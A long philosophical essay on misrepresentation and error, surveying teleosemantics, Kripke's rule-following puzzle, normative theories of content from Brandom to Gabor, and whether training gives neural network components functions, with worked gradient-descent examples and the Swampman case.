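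In her 2000 *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan points out that, on a suitable reading, the chess machine's table could represent any position, including P2. This undermines the account of error, because the machine made no mistake if the table represents P2.

Cummins could require neighbouring cells in the table to correspond to neighbouring squares on the board. Shea agrees that isomorphism is a demanding condition once we specify the relations on both sides. But even if we also decide which symbol stands for which piece, the table would still fit up to eight different positions, because neighbouring cells still correspond to neighbouring squares when we rotate the table or flip it over. We would also need a reason for choosing adjacency over other relations. The dissertation *Isomorphism in mind* argues that realism about properties, the view that some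 properties are real independently of how we describe things, does not restrict isomorphisms enough to solve the problem.

The obvious reason for reading the table one way up is that the machine's program reads it that way, but that is a fact about how the table is used. Millikan argues that content depends on the systematic rule the consumer is designed to follow. Without such a rule, a table could count as correct even if it was upside down for the mechanism that had to use it. She also points out that Cummins seems to rely on a rule of this kind himself when he says that a system's scheme can force it into error.

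Cummins and four co-authors returned to the issue in 2006 with *Representation and unexploited content*, which argues that a representation can have content that the system is currently unable to exploit, and that teleosemantics cannot allow for this. An example from Cummins's book shows why one might think so. Galileo drew figures in which height stood for time and width for velocity, so that the area represented the distance a body had travelled. If the acceleration varied, one side of the figure was curved, and the standard geometry of his day could not be used to compare the resulting areas, even though they still represented distances.

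This is a good reason not to limit a representation's content to what its owner can already do with it. But the curved figures represented distances because Galileo was following a rule that he could use with straight-sided ones. Similarly, on Millikan's theory, a bee dance at exactly 84 degrees can have a meaning even if no bee has ever danced at that angle, because the rule that bees follow covers it. So it seems that use has to determine the rule, even if the rule gives content to representations that nobody can use yet.

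Shea goes further and argues that in Millikan's theory functions alone fix content, and the isomorphism follows from them. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* defends another option, which is to count only the isomorphisms that a system can exploit.

### What fixes the target

Cummins's account of targets also involves function, because a target depends on what an intender is for. Millikan takes him to be relying on a theory of functions like her own, and thinks much of his view is hers in different words.

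Distinguishing content from target changes little in simple cases like the frog's. A detector just "lights up" when its target is present, so it has almost no internal structure and, on Cummins's view, almost no content of its own. If the frog's state is a detector, whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends almost entirely on what the state has the function of detecting, and Millikan and Neander already disagreed about that. Cummins admitted at the outset that his approach might amount to "little more than squeezing the balloon in a different place".

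He still seems right that a theory of error needs to explain targets as well as contents. Suppose a horse is standing behind a hedge, a few yards from the woman at the fence. Her "horse" state would be true of that horse, and "there is a horse in the field" would also be true. She is mistaken only because she applies the state to the animal by the fence. A theory that explained only why the state means "horse" would not explain her mistake.

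Her visual system may have the function of representing whatever is in front of her, which would make the cow its target. People can also choose their targets, as when someone decides to work out what is making a noise behind the hedge. Cummins says that in conscious cases like this, the target is literally what the person intends to represent. A naturalistic theory would still have to explain where that intention gets its content, as it would for the teacher's intention in Dretske's account of learning.

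## Theories that ground content in norms of reasoning

Someone who intends to add two numbers has a rule in mind that allows only one right answer. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument, drawn from Wittgenstein's work, that no fact about the person makes this the rule they have in mind rather than another. Some philosophers have concluded that content must depend on norms of reasoning, such as what people ought to believe given their reasons, or what they commit themselves to by holding a belief.

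### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always used "+" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, and wants to go on using the sign as before, she should now answer 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but he asks which fact about her makes it false. The sceptic lets her remember everything she has ever done or thought, so the problem is not that she lacks evidence. She might say that she learned a general procedure, such as counting two heaps of marbles together. But she has used the word "count" only a limited number of times, so the sceptic can reinterpret that word too.

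A popular answer is that she means plus because she is disposed to give the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with this:

1. Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. A function that differs from plus only for those numbers fits all her dispositions.
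2. People can be disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he adds badly. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other function and calculates it perfectly.
3. A disposition determines only what she will answer. Kripke thinks that if she means plus, she *should* answer 125, whether or not she will.

In reply to the first problem, Simon Blackburn argued that even a glass has unlimited dispositions. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to be world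 champion.

Jared Warren replies to the second problem by counting only the answers people give when they are clear-headed. His reply resembles the earlier attempt to save causal theories by appealing to normal circumstances, and has a similar weakness. A clear-headed answer of 125 is right if the woman means plus and wrong if she means quus, so we can treat her clear-headed answers as correct only if we already know which she means.

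Toribio uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that helps explain the third problem. A detective follows a man around a shop and writes down everything he buys. The detective's list may be identical to the man's own shopping list. But if the detective's list doesn't match what the man bought, the list is wrong, whereas a mismatch with the shopping list usually means that the man bought the wrong things. Kripke wants a fact about meaning that sets a standard for what someone does, as the shopping list does, but a description of someone's dispositions is like the detective's list because it only describes behaviour.

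### Millikan's hoverflies

Teleosemantics has an answer to Kripke, because a purpose can differ from a disposition. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, begins with male hoverflies, which dart after passing females. To intercept a female, the male has to turn by an angle that depends on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it moves:

turn = a − v/10 ± 180°

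Here a is the angle of the image from the centre of the retina, in degrees, and v is its speed in degrees per second. If a is 60 and v is 100, he must turn through 130°. He presumably doesn't calculate this, but an inherited mechanism makes him turn in accordance with the rule.

The "quoverfly" rule is the same except that the male does nothing when v is between 500 and 510 in one direction. If no female ever passed a male at an angle that produced those speeds, both rules fit every past success. Millikan argues that the males succeeded because they followed the simpler rule, since the exception does not help explain their success. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its wearer warm because of the fur, not the color. If all healthy males had a blind spot for those speeds, their dispositions would fit the quoverfly rule, but their purpose would still be to follow the simpler one.

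On Millikan's theory, inherited mechanisms can give rise to new purposes, as with the octopus's skin. A rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap. People do not inherit a rule for "+", but their inherited ways of forming concepts, together with lessons in arithmetic, could also give them a new purpose, that of adding. Smith's answer of 28 would then be an error, however reliably he gives it.

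Millikan's reply depends on the exception in the quoverfly rule being a real complication, not one that only looks complicated in our language. She openly assumes this, along with a distinction between natural and artificial properties. The assumption seems reasonable for flies, but it is less clear that it helps with arithmetic. David Lewis had proposed that plus is a more natural thing to mean than quus. Boghossian objected that he saw no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions, which seems to be a problem for Millikan too.

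She also leaves it to psychologists to discover how lessons in arithmetic give us this purpose. Since teleosemanticists don't even agree on what the frog's state means, it would be surprising if they could already use functions to show that people mean plus.

Kripke's "should" may require more than a purpose. Millikan identifies the normative element in meaning with purpose, but a male hoverfly that turns the wrong way fails to achieve a purpose without being to blame, as does a frog that mistimes its leap.

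### Brandom: keeping score

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic wants, and considers how we use the claim that someone means addition by "plus". We say it of Jones if his answers agree with ours often enough, and saying it is useful when, for instance, we want to buy five apples from him. But a whole community can agree on something false, so a theory based on agreement still has to explain error.

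Robert Brandom tries to ground content in norms of reasoning in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his view, claiming something is like making a promise, in that it changes what other people can hold you to. Someone who says "that's a horse" commits herself to its being an animal and rules out its being a cow. Whether she is *entitled* to the commitment depends on whether she can support it. The content of her claim consists in what it commits her to, what would entitle her to it, and what it excludes. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red may be as reliable as a person, but it makes no claim because it doesn't grasp what follows from something's being red.

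Other people keep track of her commitments and entitlements, as players keep score in a game. Suppose a friend with a better view says, "She believes of that cow that it's a horse." The friend attributes to her a commitment to the animal's being a horse, but he himself is committed to its being a cow. Brandom explains error through the difference between the commitments we attribute to others and those we accept ourselves. The friend may be wrong too, and nobody's score is final, because each of us can distinguish what everyone believes from what is so.

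According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), Brandom explains correctness in terms of what people take to be correct. But people can be mistaken about what is correct, so he has to add that they must be right about it. He accepts that his explanation therefore involves "norms all the way down". Gideon Rosen and Anandi Hattiangadi doubt that this is informative about how a practice creates norms. It would also disappoint anyone who wanted an explanation in terms of natural science.

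### Haugeland: standards that the world can frustrate

Haugeland thought that biological theories confuse error with malfunction, and that social theories similarly confuse what a community accepts with what is objectively correct. His own proposal, also in "Truth and Rule-Following", starts from the standards that people insist on in order to deal with a kind of object at all.

If a chess player finds a bishop on a square it could not have reached by legal moves, she will suspect that someone knocked the board. Similarly, if a chemist weighs a sealed flask before and after a reaction and finds that it has gained two grams, she will check the seal and then the scale. She had no trouble reading the scale either time, but together the readings describe something that her standards rule out as impossible. If she can't find a mistake after many attempts, she may have to revise those standards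 or even give them up.

Haugeland explains how thought can answer to objects and not only to other people. A chemist's skills must be able to produce results that her standards forbid, and she must refuse to tolerate such results. Her results can then show her that something is wrong, even if all her colleagues agree with her. A thermometer can give two incompatible readings, but it doesn't refuse to tolerate them, and it is a further question whether any machine could.

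The theory explains well why a scientist's mistakes differ from a heart's malfunction. But it implies that animals and small children, who don't hold themselves to such standards, can't be mistaken about an object in this sense. It also seems to describe how people find and take responsibility for errors more than what makes something an error, since the chemist's first reading may have been false before she took the second.

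### Wedgwood and Gibbard

Ralph Wedgwood uses norms more directly to explain content. He holds that only someone's *rational* dispositions determine what she thinks. Smith's habit of forgetting to carry is not rational, so it doesn't affect what he means by "+", and his answer of 28 is still a mistake. But forgetting to carry is irrational only if Smith is trying to add. If he meant a function without carrying, his habit would be rational. So we may need to know what he means before we can tell which of his dispositions are rational. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce content to something else, but less serious for someone who thinks that content and rationality have to be explained together.

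According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, Allan Gibbard makes the more limited claim that the *concept* of meaning is normative although the *property* of meaning is not. To say that Smith means plus is, roughly, to say which sentences he ought to accept. For Gibbard, a judgment about what someone ought to do expresses a plan for what to do in that person's situation. If I say that Smith means plus, I express a plan to answer 38 if I am ever in his position. The property that makes this the right answer could still be an ordinary natural one.

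Hattiangadi objects that this is circular. Plans have content too, because some actions carry them out and others don't, so Gibbard seems to need facts about content to explain talk about content. Gibbard replies by comparing content with goodness. Someone who thinks goodness is pleasure can explain goodness in natural terms, but the claim that goodness is pleasure is still an ethical claim, which might amount to cheering for pleasure. Similarly, there could be a natural account of content even though accepting it would involve a normative judgment. If so, Gibbard's theory is compatible with teleosemantics and leaves to it the task of identifying the property that content consists in.

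### Burge: accurate, warranted, or both

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that perception has its own norms of accuracy, and he rejects the assumption that such norms must come either from biology or from people who can follow rules. A perceptual state represents the world as being a certain way, and by its nature it can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge calls the resulting standards natural norms. Nobody has to set or understand them, so they apply to animals and infants as well as adults.

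Burge denies that these norms are norms of biological success. An inaccurate state may help an animal survive as well as an accurate one, so he concludes that representing accurately is a different kind of function from contributing to fitness. Millikan can accept that false states are sometimes useful, as when the bird avoids a snake by luck. The two disagree about whether past usefulness gives a state its content. Burge thinks that an animal's content depends partly on how its kind has interacted with its surroundings, but he sees no need to reduce accuracy to anything else. Vision science explains how animals come to see things accurately or inaccurately, and he takes its success as reason enough to accept that they do.

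Burge also thinks that many teleosemantic examples involve no representation at all. He holds that perception requires *constancies*, which are abilities to represent a feature of the world as the same while its effects on the senses change. When a dog runs away from us, its image on the retina shrinks, but we see an animal of the same size getting farther away. The magnets in Dretske's bacteria have no such ability, so Burge would say that they only register the magnetic field and can't misrepresent it. A teleosemanticist could accept constancies as a condition on representation and still ask why an accurate state counts as a success.

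Burge's clearest contribution to the subject of error is to distinguish whether a belief is true from whether it is warranted. A belief is warranted if the believer has formed it well, given the limits of her abilities and information. Some warrants consist of reasons she could give, while others, which Burge calls entitlements, do not. A child who sees a ball in front of her is entitled to believe it is there, even if she has never thought about whether her eyes are reliable.

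This kind of entitlement depends on the child's perception working properly and being reliable in the sort of environment that gave her perceptual states their content. It doesn't have to be reliable on this particular occasion. If someone has secretly replaced the ball with a very good hologram, her belief is false but still warranted. A lucky guess that there was a ball behind the sofa would be true but unwarranted.

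This explains how a belief can be reasonable and still be as false as any other error, since it can meet the standard of good reasoning without meeting the standard of truth.

### Whether "correct" implies "ought"

Kripke's third problem assumes that meaning something has consequences for what one ought to do. Boghossian defends this in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his reasoning as a short argument:

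1. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. So if "green" means green, a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Hattiangadi accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. We sometimes use "correct" for what someone ought to do, but here it may simply mean "true". The premise then sorts uses of "green" into true and false, as we might sort stones into heavy and light, and it doesn't follow that anyone ought to use the word in a particular way. If I call a red postbox green, I say something false, perhaps for a good reason, but I don't break a rule of meaning.

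Defenders of the argument answer that "correct" never just names the feature that makes something correct. In Rosen's example, to call a performance of the Moonlight Sonata correct is to say both that the pianist played certain notes and that those notes make such a performance correct. Even if this is right about music, it would take a separate argument to show that truth is more than a sorting of sentences.

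The conclusion is also hard to state plausibly. As it stands, it requires speakers to apply "green" to every green thing in the world, which nobody can do. A weaker version, that a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing *only if* it is green, doesn't forbid her from calling a red thing green. It implies only that she has no obligation to. Daniel Whiting suggests saying that she *may* apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green, which doesn't require her to apply the word to every green thing.

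The same difficulties arise for the rule that one ought to believe something if and only if it is true. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi argue that replacing "ought" with "may" makes this rule too weak to explain why we should follow evidence. Glüer and Wikforss add that nobody could be guided by the original rule. To apply it to whether it is raining, I must first decide whether it is raining, and the rule then requires me to believe whatever I have decided.

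Theories on which norms *determine* content, such as Brandom's and Wedgwood's, face a separate problem. If having a belief requires following a rule, and following a rule requires an intention to follow it, then that intention also has content, which must depend on another rule, and so on without end. One way out is to say that a rule can apply to people who are not following it. In ice hockey, the rule against spearing an opponent with the stick applies even to a player who does so deliberately. But hockey players have accepted the rules of hockey, and it is less clear what would make a rule of thought apply to someone who had accepted no rules.

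Glüer, Wikforss and Hattiangadi seem right that falsehood alone does not imply that anyone has done something they ought not to do. But this leaves most of Kripke's puzzle unsolved. A theory of error still has to explain why 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57 and 5 is not, even if "correct" means only "true". It needs an "ought" only to say which errors a person should have avoided.

### A truth norm from purposes

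In *Deontic Intentionality*, Gabor (2024) tries to derive an "ought" from the materials teleosemantics uses. He defends the strong rule that one ought to believe p if and only if p, and argues that we already treat ourselves as bound by it when we try to reach agreement in conversation.

Gabor's derivation starts with a notion of purpose that covers social arrangements as well as organisms. On his account, a belief is a readiness to produce signals with a certain content, whose purpose is to adapt their recipients to the facts. An animal has limited uses for true beliefs because its life is organised around a limited range of ends. People, however, make their living by forming an endless variety of groups. They rely on these groups to find out truths, and they pass on their own beliefs to help the groups succeed. He argues that we therefore can't set any substantive limit on the truths we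 might attain or the uses we might find for them, and that this makes us subject to the rule. The rule applies "if you're leading a human life", a condition none of us can easily opt out of.

The obvious objection is that many truths are useless, upsetting or beyond our evidence. Gabor answers that we may be required to do something even when we ought not to do it in the most readily available way. I ought to believe the truth about how many birds are on my roof, but it doesn't follow that I should climb up and count them. This makes the rule less absurd, but even if any truth might turn out to be useful, it doesn't seem to follow that we ought to believe every truth. Glüer and Wikforss could also say that the "ought" comes from the purposes of human life and not from the content of belief. Gabor could probably accept this, since he set out to build it from purposes.

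### The same false belief

These theories are easiest to compare on a single example. Alice reasonably believed that the 9:05 bus was coming, but the company had cancelled it. Millikan would explain her error with two kinds of rule. *Distal* rules concern how our beliefs should match the world, and *proximal* rules concern how we should respond to experience and to our other thoughts. We follow the proximal rules as a means of conforming to the distal ones, but even a healthy person who follows the proximal rules perfectly can end up with a false belief.

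| Theory | What is wrong with Alice's belief | What Alice has done right |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | It breaks a distal rule that she has the purpose of following | She followed her proximal rules |
| Brandom | Someone who knows about the cancellation can't endorse it | Her memories entitle her to it |
| Haugeland | It conflicts with how things are at the bus stop | She will not ignore the conflict when no bus comes |
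| Wedgwood | Belief is correct only if it is true | She believed rationally |
| Gibbard | It is false | We would plan to believe the same in her position |
| Burge | It is false | She is warranted |
| Glüer, Wikforss and Hattiangadi | It is false, which does not by itself break any rule | She followed her evidence |
| Gabor | She ought not to have it | She could have avoided it only by going against her evidence, which she ought not to do |

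All of them can say that Alice is mistaken even though nothing in her is broken. They disagree about whether she has failed to do something she ought to have done. Gabor says she has, and Glüer and Wikforss see no reason to think so. It sounds odd to tell Alice that she ought not to have believed in the bus, but Gabor can reply that this is only because we hear it as blame.

Now suppose the company had sent Alice a message about the cancellation, and she read it at breakfast but went to the stop anyway without thinking about it. Only the last column changes. Her belief is false in the same way as before, but she no longer has a warrant, or an entitlement in Brandom's sense. A rule to believe only what is true doesn't distinguish the two cases, because she broke it in both. The second error is culpable because she had a reason to give up the belief and could have recognised it.

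## Whether training gives a network's parts functions

Nobody holds an image classifier to its commitments the way Brandom's scorekeepers hold one another to theirs. Under teleosemantics, though, a state needs only a suitable function to have a standard of correctness. An artificial neural network did not evolve, but training adjusted its parts until it did well at some task. Whether this gives the parts functions depends on how training works and on which definition of function we accept. The functions might instead come from the people who build and use the network.

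### How gradient training works

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for whether the photograph shows a horse. The output depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*, which determine how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. Engineers typically set the weights by stochastic gradient descent, which *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* describes as the usual way to fit such a system to data. It repeats four steps:

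1. Run the network on a few examples.
2. Calculate the *loss*, L, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones.
3. Calculate the *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

If θ stands for all the weights together, the fourth step is

θ ← θ − η∇L,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the change.

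Suppose a tiny network has a mane detector and a grass detector, each of which outputs 1 if the photograph contains its feature and 0 if not. The network's score is a × mane + b × grass, where a and b are the weights. The score should be 1 for a horse and 0 for any other animal, and the loss is the squared difference between the actual score and the correct one. The weights start at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and the learning rate η is 0.1.

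- The first photograph shows a horse on grass. The score is 0.3, so the loss is 0.49. The gradient is −1.4 for each weight, so both weights rise by 0.14, to 0.24 and 0.34. The same photograph would now score 0.58.
- The second shows a cow on grass. The score is 0.34 when it should be 0. The gradient is 0.68 for b, which falls to about 0.27. It is 0 for a, because the mane detector was off and did not contribute to the mistake.

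If training continues with photographs like these, a approaches 1 and b approaches 0, so the network comes to rely on the mane alone, although nobody programmed it to ignore grass. In a real network, training also produces the detectors by adjusting the weights in earlier layers.

### What training shares with natural selection

Natural selection requires variation, differential survival and inheritance. The table compares the two processes on each.

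| | Natural selection | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Many individuals differ at the same time, partly through random mutation | There is one network at a time. The gradient gives the effects of possible small changes, but nobody builds the altered networks |
| Differential survival | Some variants leave more offspring than others | No network outlives a rival. Each update replaces the weights with slightly different ones that usually do better |
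| Inheritance | Offspring receive their parents' genes | Each version keeps the previous version's weights, apart from the latest change |

Of the features of natural selection, inheritance has the closest match in training. The main difference is that training adjusts a single network, with no population of competitors. Selection can favour longer legs in antelopes only after some antelopes have longer legs and leave more young, whereas the gradient can favour a larger weight that no network has ever had.

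But a weight's actual effects help explain why it keeps its value. Once a is close to 1, it stays there because it gives the right scores, and if it started to cause mistakes, the next updates would change it. So training resembles selection in the way that matters for functions, since in both a part persists because of something it does.

Engineers also often train several networks from different random starting weights and keep the best one. This is selection from a population in the ordinary sense, but it selects among whole networks.

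### Which definitions of function fit

Neander's 1991 definition does not apply to networks as it stands, because it refers to genes and to an organism's ancestors. Dretske and Shea do not require ancestors or a population. For Dretske, the mane detector has a function if learning recruited it to control the score because manes indicated horses, although his demand for a perfect correlation would exclude most real detectors. For Shea, learning from feedback is one of the processes that can stabilise an outcome. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that some of a chatbot's internal states persist through further training because the information they carry helps the model to answer correctly.

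The philosopher Justin Garson's position is harder to apply. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a biological population. The trait need not make copies of itself, a point Garson defends further in *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016). He wants to explain how a brain area can have the function of recognising written words, although writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced such an area. He proposes that synapses, the connections between neurons, can undergo selection within one lifetime.

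Garson's main example comes from experiments in the 1960s by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who deprived kittens of sight in one eye for their first few months. Afterwards, most cells in the kittens' visual cortex responded only to the other eye, whereas in normal cats about 80% respond to both. In kittens raised in darkness, however, almost as many cells responded to both eyes as in normal kittens. So the deprived eye's connections disappeared because they lost a competition with the other eye's connections, not merely because they went unused. They may have competed for a chemical that synapses need and that the target cell supplies in limited amounts.

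Garson contrasts this with *neural construction*, in which activity adds or strengthens connections but does not preserve some rather than others. He thinks construction alone does not create functions, because nearly all activity strengthens the synapses involved, and all of those synapses would then have functions. He thinks selection does not have to involve competition, but it does require some synapses to last longer than others in the same population.

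This requirement avoids a known problem with Wright's definition, which gives a function to anything that persists because of what it does, even a man's grip on a live electric pole that he cannot let go of. A similar case arises in neural networks, many of which have units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's weights make its input negative for every training example, the gradient for those weights is zero, and training does not change them. The weights persist because they keep the unit's output at zero, so on Wright's definition that would be their function.

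To form a population in Garson's sense, a network's weights must affect one another's chances of persisting, whether by competing or by cooperating. Rocks eroding at different rates on a beach are not a population, because what happens to one makes no difference to the next. Weights do affect one another, through the loss they share. A large mane weight, for example, leaves less error for the grass weight to correct. Suppose that in the training photographs every horse stands on grass and every other animal is indoors and has no mane. The mane weight a and the grass weight b will rise together from their original values until they add up to 1, ending at 0.45 and 0.55. If a had started at 0.8, the scores would have been right from the beginning, and b would have stayed at 0.2.

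But the weights affect only one another's size, and a very small weight persists as well as a large one. Training is closer to Garson's differential retention when engineers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss. Garson's definition still covers only biological populations. That restriction is reasonable in a theory of biological function, but it is no reason to deny that a network could have functions of a similar kind.

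We probably also do not need a population to exclude cases like the silent unit. We can instead require that a part persisted because it helped the system succeed at its task. That requirement excludes the silent unit, which never lowered the loss, but not the mane weight, which persisted because it did. This favours Shea's approach over Garson's, at least for learning.

On Millikan's theory, a part can also derive its function from whatever produced it, as a new pattern on an octopus's skin does. A network's parts might derive their functions from the training procedure, which engineers use for their own purposes. Garson objects that it is often unclear which mechanism gives a new structure its function. The brain area for written words might derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking correlations. In a network, we would similarly have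 to choose between the function of lowering the loss and the function of doing what the engineers wanted.

### Whether selection reaches single parts

The loss measures how well the whole network performs, but this doesn't rule out training giving functions to its parts. Natural selection also acts largely on whole organisms, and hearts still have functions because differences between hearts affected which organisms survived. Training by gradient is more specific than natural selection, since the gradient contains a separate number for each weight, which is how the photograph of the cow changed b but not a.

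This does not mean that each weight has its own function. The gradient for one weight depends on the other weights' values, so the same change can help one network and hurt another. In large networks, a single unit often contributes to several tasks, and a single task depends on patterns across many units. These patterns may be better candidates for having functions than the units or weights. The question arises even for Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013 that gives each word a list of numbers. A talk at Umeå University on applying teleosemantics to Word2Vec discussed the debate over which parts of a network are the vehicles of representation.

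A network can also go wrong even when each part does what training made it do. Suppose the network whose weights ended at 0.45 and 0.55 labels anything that scores above 0.5 a horse. It made no mistakes on its training photographs. When shown a cow on grass, it gives a score of 0.55 and labels the cow a horse. The grass detector has correctly detected grass and raised the score, which is how it helped during training. If the label means "horse", this is an error without a malfunction.

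But the training photographs alone do not determine that the label means "horse". "Animal on grass" would fit them equally well, so the disjunction problem returns. We could rule out that reading by appealing to the engineers' aim, which was to build a network that finds horses.

### Functions that come from people

Artefacts such as doorbells normally get their functions from people. Engineers who design a clock can also give each gear a purpose, because they know what the gears do. Engineers who train a network usually don't know what its internal parts do. Hurshman argued in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that the parts of such networks have no functions derived from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about them.

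Iwan Williams answers this argument in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper on the programme of the ESPP (2026) conference, the meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. He defines a *deployment function* at two levels:

1. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

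The second definition does not require anyone to know about the component. Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contributed to that by forming the plates. Williams concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function.

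Williams sets three tests for a theory of the functions that give AI systems their content. The functions must be normative, so that a part can fail to do what it is supposed to do, they must allow for misrepresentation, and they must be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain. He thinks that functions based on training history pass the first two tests but not the third. Researchers who study the insides of a network mostly want to predict and prevent failures in the tasks people use it for now, which may differ from the task it was trained on.

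The third test supports deployment functions less than he suggests, because an explanation of a failure in present use can depend on the training history. If a farmer wants to know why her network labels cows as horses, the most useful answer may be that every horse in its training photographs stood on grass.

Williams's explanation of the first two tests also has a problem. He says that a component malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution, and that it misrepresents if it has the function of carrying information about something and fails to do so. Together, these statements imply that every misrepresentation by a component is a malfunction, which removes the distinction between a healthy eye fooled by the dark and a damaged one. Williams could restore the distinction by reserving "malfunction" for failures caused by a fault in the component itself, but he would then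 need to say what a fault is in a part that nobody designed.

Designers, deployers and users can also want different things. A company might deploy a chatbot to keep people talking, while its customers use it to find out facts. The same internal state could help with one purpose and hinder the other, and Williams's definition gives no basis for choosing between them. We could accept that the state has two functions, as a stone can be a doorstop for one person and a paperweight for another. But whether the state was in error on a given occasion would depend on whose purpose we had in mind.

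### One state with two standards

Training and deployment can also give the same state different functions. Suppose engineers hire a man to label photographs of a field, and he labels every cow photographed at night "horse". They train a network to match his labels, and it develops an internal state, H, that is active for horses in daylight and for cows at night. A farmer then uses the network to count her horses.

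| What sets off H | If H has the function of predicting the label | If H has the function of detecting horses |
|---|---|---|
| Horse in daylight | Correct | Correct |
| Cow at night, which the man would call a horse | Correct | Error |
| Horse in a patterned rug, which he would call a cow | Error | Correct |
| Cow in daylight | Error | Error |

The history of training supports "what the man calls a horse" better than "horse" as the meaning of H. Responding to cows at night lowered the loss every time, so these responses are part of what explains why H exists. Millikan says that the frog's state means "food" although pellets sometimes trigger it, but that case is different because snapping at pellets never fed a frog.

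*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes a more general objection of this kind. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals without language, which natural selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing, and Cojocariu argues that it loses its explanatory force for systems selected for producing adequate language. The example of H suggests a narrower conclusion. Training may well give a state a function, but that function concerns whatever the loss measured, which need not be what interests the system's users.

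The farmer's purpose gives H the standard she wants, and H is wrong about the cow at night by that standard. But the standard resembles the one that makes a doorbell's ring false when nobody has pressed the button. If she sold the network to someone who studied how people label photographs, the same response to the same cow would be correct. The woman at the fence, however, is wrong about her cow regardless of what anyone else wants to use her for. If a network's states can be wrong in that way, it cannot be because of their deployment functions.

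### Swampman

Functions that come from training depend on the past, so they face a well-known objection. In his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind", the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and moves into his house, and nobody notices a difference.

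Swampman is an exact copy of Davidson, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Davidson thought that Swampman does not recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that his words mean nothing, because he never learned them. Davidson was not defending teleosemantics, but the case is a problem for it, because Swampman's parts have no history of selection and so, on most versions of the theory, have no functions. If he saw a cow at night and his brain entered the "horse" state, he would not be mistaken. If the lightning had copied a man with a torn heart valve, the copy's heart would not be malfunctioning either. Most people find this hard to believe, and a doctor would still want to repair the valve.

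Millikan and Neander accept the result and argue that many biological kinds depend on history. A chance duplicate of a cow would not be a cow, because it would have no cow ancestors, and functions and thoughts may depend on history in the same way. The comparison makes the result more consistent but not much easier to accept, because attributing beliefs to Swampman would predict his behaviour as well as attributing them to Davidson did.

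Papineau replies, according to Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, that teleosemantics is a claim like "water is H2O". Imagining a liquid that behaves like water but has a different composition doesn't refute that claim. Similarly, a theory of what representation is in the actual world doesn't have to cover every creature we can imagine.

According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but holds that they can come to represent things once he interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises what works. Demski similarly suggests that Swampman's brain would soon begin to improve the fit between his thoughts and the world. This seems plausible for states that guide his hands, which he could correct within minutes. It is less clear how feedback would give content to his apparent memories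 of Davidson's childhood, since he might never test them.

### Two kinds of optimisation

Demski takes the meaning of a thing to be what it has been optimised to reflect, and he distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is *historically optimised* if a process such as evolution or gradient descent optimised it. It is *structurally optimised* if the hypothesis that it serves some purpose predicts its features well, whatever its origin. Swampman is structurally but not historically optimised. His eyes, for example, have the features we would expect in organs for seeing.

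Structural optimisation lets Swampman have thoughts, but it also gives meaning to some accidents. In a large enough universe, drifting gas will occasionally form the shape "1+1=2". The hypothesis that the gas is there to express a truth would predict gas in general badly, but would predict that patch at that moment very well. Demski thinks anyone who chooses the structural reading has to accept that the patch means something. He regards both readings as reasonable and does not settle on one.

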